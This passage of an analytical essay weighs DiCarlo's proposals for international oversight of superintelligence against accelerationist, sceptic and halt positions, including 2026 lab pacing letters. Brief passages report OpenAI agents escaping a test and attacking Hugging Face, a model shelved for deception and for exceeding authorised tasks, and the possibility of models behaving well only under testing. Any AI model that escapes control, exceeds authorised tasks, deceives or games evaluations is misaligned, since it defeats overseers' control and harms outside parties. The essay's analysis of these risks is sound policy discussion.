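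Bullock also prefers the agency's machine to be an "open agency", in which many separate AI components propose, check and carry out plans, rather than a single agent that does everything. He argues that this design, which resembles the specialised "angels" that DiCarlo considered, could be safer, more transparent and easier to control.

But Bullock describes an idealised scenario in which the world has already created a single AGI and put an agency in charge of it. His agency would control the machine, whereas DiCarlo's body would police the people building one. Bullock therefore says more than DiCarlo about who should take part in oversight, but his proposal doesn't obviously help with a country that refuses to join.

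### Whether chips could play the part of uranium

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that AI is "nothing like nukes", but he also asked whether chips could be like uranium. The remarks are compatible because the first is about how the technology behaves and the second is about how to detect it. Governments that know where the uranium and plutonium are have a good idea of who might be building a bomb. Nvidia designs the best AI chips and factories in Taiwan make them, so perhaps governments could track the chips too, though DiCarlo's own answer was "maybe yes, maybe no".

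Inspectors could detect some signs of a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a project, at least with 2024 methods, would need enormous data centres, which satellites can easily see. Governments could also monitor electricity use, trace chip supplies and listen to whistleblowers.

The comparison with uranium weakens further when inspectors need to know how chips are being used. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment. Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. There's no similar measurement for chips, because the same chip could answer a customer's question today and help train a dangerous model tomorrow. Thieves can also copy a trained model because it is a file, which they can't do with uranium.

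Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Arms control works best when a technology's military version looks different from its civilian one and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman reject a treaty that covers all of it. They think superintelligence meets both, because a project to build it would stand out by its size and no economy depends on superintelligence until the project succeeds.

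Inspectors may not be able to tell from a data centre's size whether it is being used to build superintelligence, because the companies that want to build it also sell chatbots and need very large data centres for both. Inspectors would have to find out what was running inside, which again raises the problem of secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states separate the computers that train such systems from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other.

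They also concede that control would get harder if developers learned to train a model across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms needed much less computing power. A clever design can reduce the uranium a bomb needs, but only to a minimum set by physics, whereas nobody knows the minimum number of chips needed for a superintelligence.

According to Convergence Analysis, its work on tracking chips led to a joint proposal for a chip registry with researchers from RAND and two other think tanks, which reached the US House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 and then stalled. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan makes such a registry easier to run, but it also gives rivals something to fight over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

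### Objections to the accord

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, thinks national rules may be enough, according to one of DiCarlo's interviewers. McKernon and colleagues want national registers largely because national governments already have courts and can collect fines. Bostrom describes a model in which companies develop AGI within a government-defined framework, which he considers close to the present arrangement. In June 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that the US regulate advanced AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aeroplanes.

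National rules could do a lot, since many of the leading labs are American. But a country with strict rules risks falling behind its competitors, just as a lab does when it slows down alone, and politicians who try to tighten the rules will be told that China will get ahead. In *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence* (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025), DiCarlo calls global governance essential. The two approaches are compatible, because an international body would need national registers to identify what to inspect.

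It is much harder to see how anyone would enforce the accord against a great power. DiCarlo has said that force might be the only answer to a catastrophic violator, and he told Jacobsen that it should be possible to shut down a country that misuses AI "very, very quickly". Force might work against a small country, but using it against the US or China would mean a war between nuclear powers, one of the disasters the accord should prevent.

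Katzke and Futerman expect an accord to need very little enforcement, because a state that trusts its rivals to hold back has no reason to cheat. They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs once its survival is at stake. If they are right, DiCarlo's proposal for a body that punishes violators makes sense for companies, which a fine can deter, but great powers will keep to the accord only if they want to. If states would cheat even when they trust their rivals, no body is likely to be strong enough to stop them.

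Other critics would worry about a body that *was* strong enough. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could lead to a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses it to watch and control everyone, or to an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its authority to private groups with AGI of their own. An international agency that owned the only superintelligence would be an obvious route to despotism. DiCarlo can partly answer this, because the body he proposes would only need to stop other people's projects. But officials who could close any data centre in the world would have a great deal of power, and he doesn't say who could overrule them.

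The companies might also capture the body, so that it protected them from competitors instead of the public from them. McKernon and colleagues point to the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency Amodei wants to copy. It lets some companies certify parts of their own work, and investigators blamed shortcomings in Boeing's certification for some of the company's recent failures and crashes. McKernon and colleagues would keep the register inside government, partly so that officials develop their own expertise. That seems sensible, though a government could still let the largest labs write the rules.

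### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2024 DiCarlo complained that nobody was putting the brakes on. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the tools ready for later use and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. There is no sign that DiCarlo's book influenced the letter.

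The signatories said that competitive pressure prevents any single lab from stepping back. This is good evidence for DiCarlo's account of the race because the signatories are in it. It is weaker evidence for King Kong, since they were openly worried and kept building. A lab can also stop alone for a while. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, though a temporary pause after a scare is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind permanently.

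Anthropic had already gone further than the letter. On 4 June, Axios reported, it became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. It disclosed that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. AI building its own successors is very close to what DiCarlo means by technoselection. He would presumably also welcome the call for global coordination, since a pause in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

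Amodei's plan for aviation-style regulation, from the same month, is national. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. DiCarlo had complained that governments paid too little attention to existential risk, and loss of control is the part of it that worries him most. Giving governments the power to block dangerous models would also fill a gap in the registry proposal, which has no licences. Large labs can afford compulsory tests better than small ones can, so capture is a worry here too. But the power to block would presumably fall mostly on frontier labs, including Amodei's own.

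OpenAI moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Some of his researchers put it more strongly. Leo Gao, quoted in Axios, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Alex Zhao, another signatory, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If Zhao is right, states may race even when holding back would serve them better under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

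A government that held the labs back might also make many of its voters poorer, since Axios ties roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI. American labs and officials also fear losing the lead to China, where open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. Such models are also a problem for DiCarlo's accord. The oversight body he proposes could shut down a data centre but could not recall a file that thousands of people had already copied, so it would have to act before the developer released the model.

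## Where he disagrees with sceptics, accelerationists and supporters of a halt

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that he is a realist, not a doomsayer, and that he wants the best AI can offer while limiting the worst. He places himself between Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants development to stop. A position between two extremes isn't necessarily right, since one of the extremes could be correct.

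### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) says that everything good depends on economic growth, and that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates and the rest goes to other people. Andreessen thinks AI would do more good than earlier technologies because it can help with nearly any problem. He says medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics too. He concludes that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths, which he calls "a form of murder".

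Andreessen also thinks the fear of AI rests on a confusion. In a June 2023 essay, he says that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology (Andreessen, 2023). *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to him from the venture capital firm Point Nine, quotes him as saying that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because "it's not alive".

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the opposite case in *The Problem* (2024). It argues that AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with something like today's methods.

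DiCarlo makes this view sound more hopeless than it is. He describes Yudkowsky as saying that we're doomed whatever we do, but adds that Yudkowsky wants to shut everything down now, which would be pointless if nothing could help. MIRI thinks an aggressive enough policy could still prevent the catastrophe. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed one such policy in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). DiCarlo also wants an international agreement, but his would let the work continue until somebody went too far, and supporters of a halt think any further work goes too far.

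### Two kinds of sceptic

Andreessen, Yudkowsky and DiCarlo all expect AI to become extremely powerful, but the computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't, at least not from the companies now trying to build it. Newport (2026) says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as an old story that lets people avoid the technical details.

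But Newport is alarmed by what companies' belief in superintelligence leads them to do. His example is OpenAI's cybersecurity test, in which agents escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He compares the test to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping one stays on the road long enough to win a prize. He wants somebody to intervene, so he and DiCarlo could support many of the same rules for different reasons.

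James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, makes a political objection in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema in December 2025. He thinks that talk of superintelligence serves the people building AI, who get enormous investments and light regulation if they can present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians. Meanwhile, the public gives less attention to people whom AI is harming now, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

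O'Sullivan and DiCarlo disagree about how much attention governments have paid to existential risk. DiCarlo complained in 2024 that governments were neglecting it. O'Sullivan says they put most of their energy into speculative future systems, and he cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and a US executive order whose strictest requirements covered the largest models. These examples are decent evidence that DiCarlo exaggerated the neglect, though the American one was weaker by the time O'Sullivan wrote, because President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025.

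The charge of self-interest doesn't fit DiCarlo very well, since he doesn't sell AI and wants to take power away from the companies that do. O'Sullivan also says that a rich movement pays for research on existential risk. Some of Convergence Analysis's funders do fit that description, but that doesn't make DiCarlo wrong.

O'Sullivan's better objection is that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. DiCarlo, following Sam Harris, mostly accepts that AGI is inevitable and then asks how to make it safe. A supporter of a halt could say that DiCarlo concedes the most important question at the outset.

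### How close superintelligence is

In 2024 DiCarlo said that people expected AGI in 2 to 10 years, or between 2026 and 2034, so nobody can prove the forecast wrong until 2034 has passed. His employer, Convergence Analysis, leaned towards the early part of that range. It wrote in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive within five years, and had just published a report on seven plausible routes to AI that transforms society by 2035. MIRI was less definite. In *The Problem*, it said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades.

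O'Sullivan distrusts all such dates. Researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century, and the date has kept slipping. A forecast of five to twenty years is also convenient, because it is soon enough to attract investors but too distant for anyone to be held to it. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast made without evidence. But DiCarlo's own forecast has become shorter, from at least forty years to about four.

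Two results from November 2026 are more useful than the forecasts. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge, quoted by thezvi, says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

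This is much stronger evidence for DiCarlo's view than his own examples of chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go. The computer that beat Kasparov could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes code and drafts letters. The same evidence is awkward for Newport, who had written ten weeks earlier that many of the most impressive AI systems have very little to do with language models.

But mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so an AI system can try an enormous number of steps and discard the bad ones. Nobody can check a peace treaty or a plan for raising a child in that way, and a system could be the best mathematician in the world and still give poor advice about both. The proof shows that AI can exceed people at one of the hardest kinds of thinking, but a superintelligence would have to do so at nearly every kind.

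The other result comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If so, a weak form of the recursive self-improvement that Newport dismisses is already happening, although people are still involved.

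One doubling isn't an intelligence explosion, however. As an invented example, suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next generation needs one and a half times as much research. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third a little under 7. In theory, an endless series of generations fits into four years. If each generation instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the waits grow from 12 months to 18 and then 27, and there is no explosion, even though AI speeds up research just as much.

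METR's estimate suggests that, on well-specified tasks at one company, AI's help has recently grown faster than the difficulty of the work. We can't infer from it how long that will last. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic announced in the same month that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

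In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. The November results are good evidence about the direction. They also give some evidence about speed in mathematics and programming, but very little about how far AI will get in everything else.

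These results also bear on DiCarlo's three camps. A system without a body proved the Riemann hypothesis, so very hard abstract thinking doesn't require a body. The embodiment camp can reply that it meant thinking like a human, and that proving theorems is a small part of that. The results don't decide between the scaling camp and the camp that expects AGI from many systems sharing what they learn, but developers can combine the two approaches by running a thousand copies of one large model.

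Whether an intelligence explosion is near may also matter less than DiCarlo thinks. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have about AI safety. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies without being superintelligent, and a government could reasonably want to prevent such attacks whatever it believes about 2034.

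### Whether anyone can build it safely

DiCarlo wants the benefits of superintelligence, particularly in medicine, as long as the safeguards come first. He discussed with Jacobsen the idea of using AI that is brilliant but not yet superintelligent to help write the ethical rules and the international accords. He credits this approach to Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technologies, and others. He said "We hope" when he considered whether it would be possible.

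MIRI has little hope of that kind, mainly because of how developers make AI. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discusses the problem in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), which distinguishes systems people "craft" from systems they "grow". An engineer who writes an ordinary program chooses what each line does. To make a modern AI model, developers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. They don't write the model's goals, and they can't reliably determine what those goals are afterwards.

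A model may therefore end up with drives that produced good scores in training but lead to different behaviour later. The usual comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to have more children, and it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. Similarly, rewarding a model for being helpful might give it a drive towards something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

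Engineers ordinarily deal with such surprises by testing, but MIRI doubts there will be enough time for it. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. If AI passes through the human range that quickly, developers will have tested their safeguards only on systems weaker than humans when they first have to rely on them with a stronger one.

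Go may be a misleading example, since the program could play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. Language models have improved more unevenly. MIRI itself expects weaker systems to have a strange mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills, and developers can learn a lot from these systems before any system surpasses them at everything. That leaves more time for DiCarlo's safeguards than AlphaGo Zero's three days of training suggest.

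DiCarlo says that nobody knows whether people can align, control or contain a superintelligence, and that they mustn't build one until they can. Together, these claims amount to a call for a halt of unknown length. He then differs from Yudkowsky mostly in being more optimistic about how soon the halt could end, but not knowing whether the problem can be solved isn't a reason for optimism.

Andreessen would object to a halt of any length because people would die waiting, and he would call that murder. But "murder" is the wrong word. Drug regulators require tests before a new medicine is sold, and some patients die before a good drug is approved. Regulators may sometimes be too slow, but hardly anyone thinks they are murderers, because the tests also keep dangerous drugs away from patients. Andreessen's charge holds only if AI carries no comparable danger.

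His reason for thinking so, that AI isn't alive, is weak. A chess program isn't alive either, and it will still defend its king.

Andreessen has a more interesting argument against DiCarlo's oversight body. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that central planners always fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. An international agency would probably be bad at deciding which AI products people need. But Andreessen defends markets because buyer and seller both gain from a deal. If a lab loses control of a superintelligence, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from it, and its prices won't have included the risk to them.

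Some people who want fast progress also see a use for caution. Rao (2026) sums up his position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A disaster could set AI back by years, as nuclear accidents did for nuclear power, so an accelerationist might accept a small delay to avoid a large one.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the few real cases to argue about. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

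DiCarlo could cite this as a safeguard that worked. The tests found a fault, and a company under heavy competitive pressure gave up a release because of it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and an accelerationist would struggle to show that a delay of about a month caused many deaths.

Yudkowsky's side could cite the same case. OpenAI, one of the world's leading labs, tried to make a well-behaved model and got a more deceptive one, which is roughly what MIRI would expect if developers grow their systems without choosing the goals. OpenAI detected the problem through testing, but tests can't guarantee how the next model will behave, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test and behave well until its release.

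Both readings seem fair. The case is good evidence that a lab can catch misbehaviour in a model that is weaker than its testers in important ways, but poor evidence that the same tests would work on a superintelligence.

### Whether it helps to tell the public

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that most people have no idea that companies are racing to build such a machine. He thinks they have a right to know, and a right to vote for politicians who understand what is happening. If a lab lost control of an AI system and the system started shutting down power grids, people would be furious that nobody had asked them.

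Much of his own work since 2024 has gone into telling them. He produced 23 episodes of his podcast, *All Thinks Considered*, in 2024 and devoted its second season entirely to AI. The guests included the philosopher Peter Singer, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Steve Omohundro. He was also trying to get Keanu Reeves, the star of *The Matrix*, to become a spokesman for AI safety.

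Convergence Analysis says ten media outlets and educational platforms, including Politico, Forbes and CBS, featured its awareness work in late 2024 and early 2025. After the book came out, DiCarlo appeared on The Good Question Podcast (2025) in March and on *On Point*, from Boston public radio station WBUR, in April, in the episode *Ask the ethicist* (2025). He also talked to Joel about scepticism and whether AI is a bubble, and to Keen On America about his hopes for medicine. Convergence planned a book tour from May 2025, with town hall discussions across the US and Canada.

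In what appears to be his most recent dated interview (Euchner and DiCarlo, 2025), DiCarlo argues that private industry is speeding towards AGI without adequate oversight, and that technologists need training in ethics as well as rules. The interview appeared in a journal for research and development managers, an audience closer to the builders of AI than to the general public.

The measured reach of this outreach was modest. Convergence reports 184,000 TikTok views for 2024. It calls them "viewers" in one place, but one person can watch several videos. Even if every view came from a different Canadian, that would be less than half of 1% of Canada's population. The newsletter gained a little over 200 subscriptions, about one for every 900 TikTok views. The two introductory courses in Toronto presumably reached far fewer people but held their attention for much longer. Book publicity took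 only about 4% of the organisation's budget for the year, too little to expect a change in national opinion.

None of these figures shows whether anyone changed their mind, let alone whether a legislature changed a law. Convergence could learn more by asking its students the same questions before and after a course. If their views barely changed, reaching more people wouldn't help much.

The public may also have become concerned about AI independently of DiCarlo since 2024, when he described it as sleepwalking. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published a survey of Americans titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That is hard to reconcile with his description but doesn't quite refute it, since people can think AI is moving too fast because of their job or their child's homework without ever having heard of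 superintelligence. The poll also covers only one country, and a fairly well-informed one.

If people have a right to know about a risk to their lives, they have it whether or not the knowledge changes anything, so DiCarlo's work doesn't need to succeed politically to be worthwhile. But he also hopes that informed voters will choose politicians who restrain the labs. That will happen only if voters care more about AI than about other election issues, and someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may still vote based on grocery prices.
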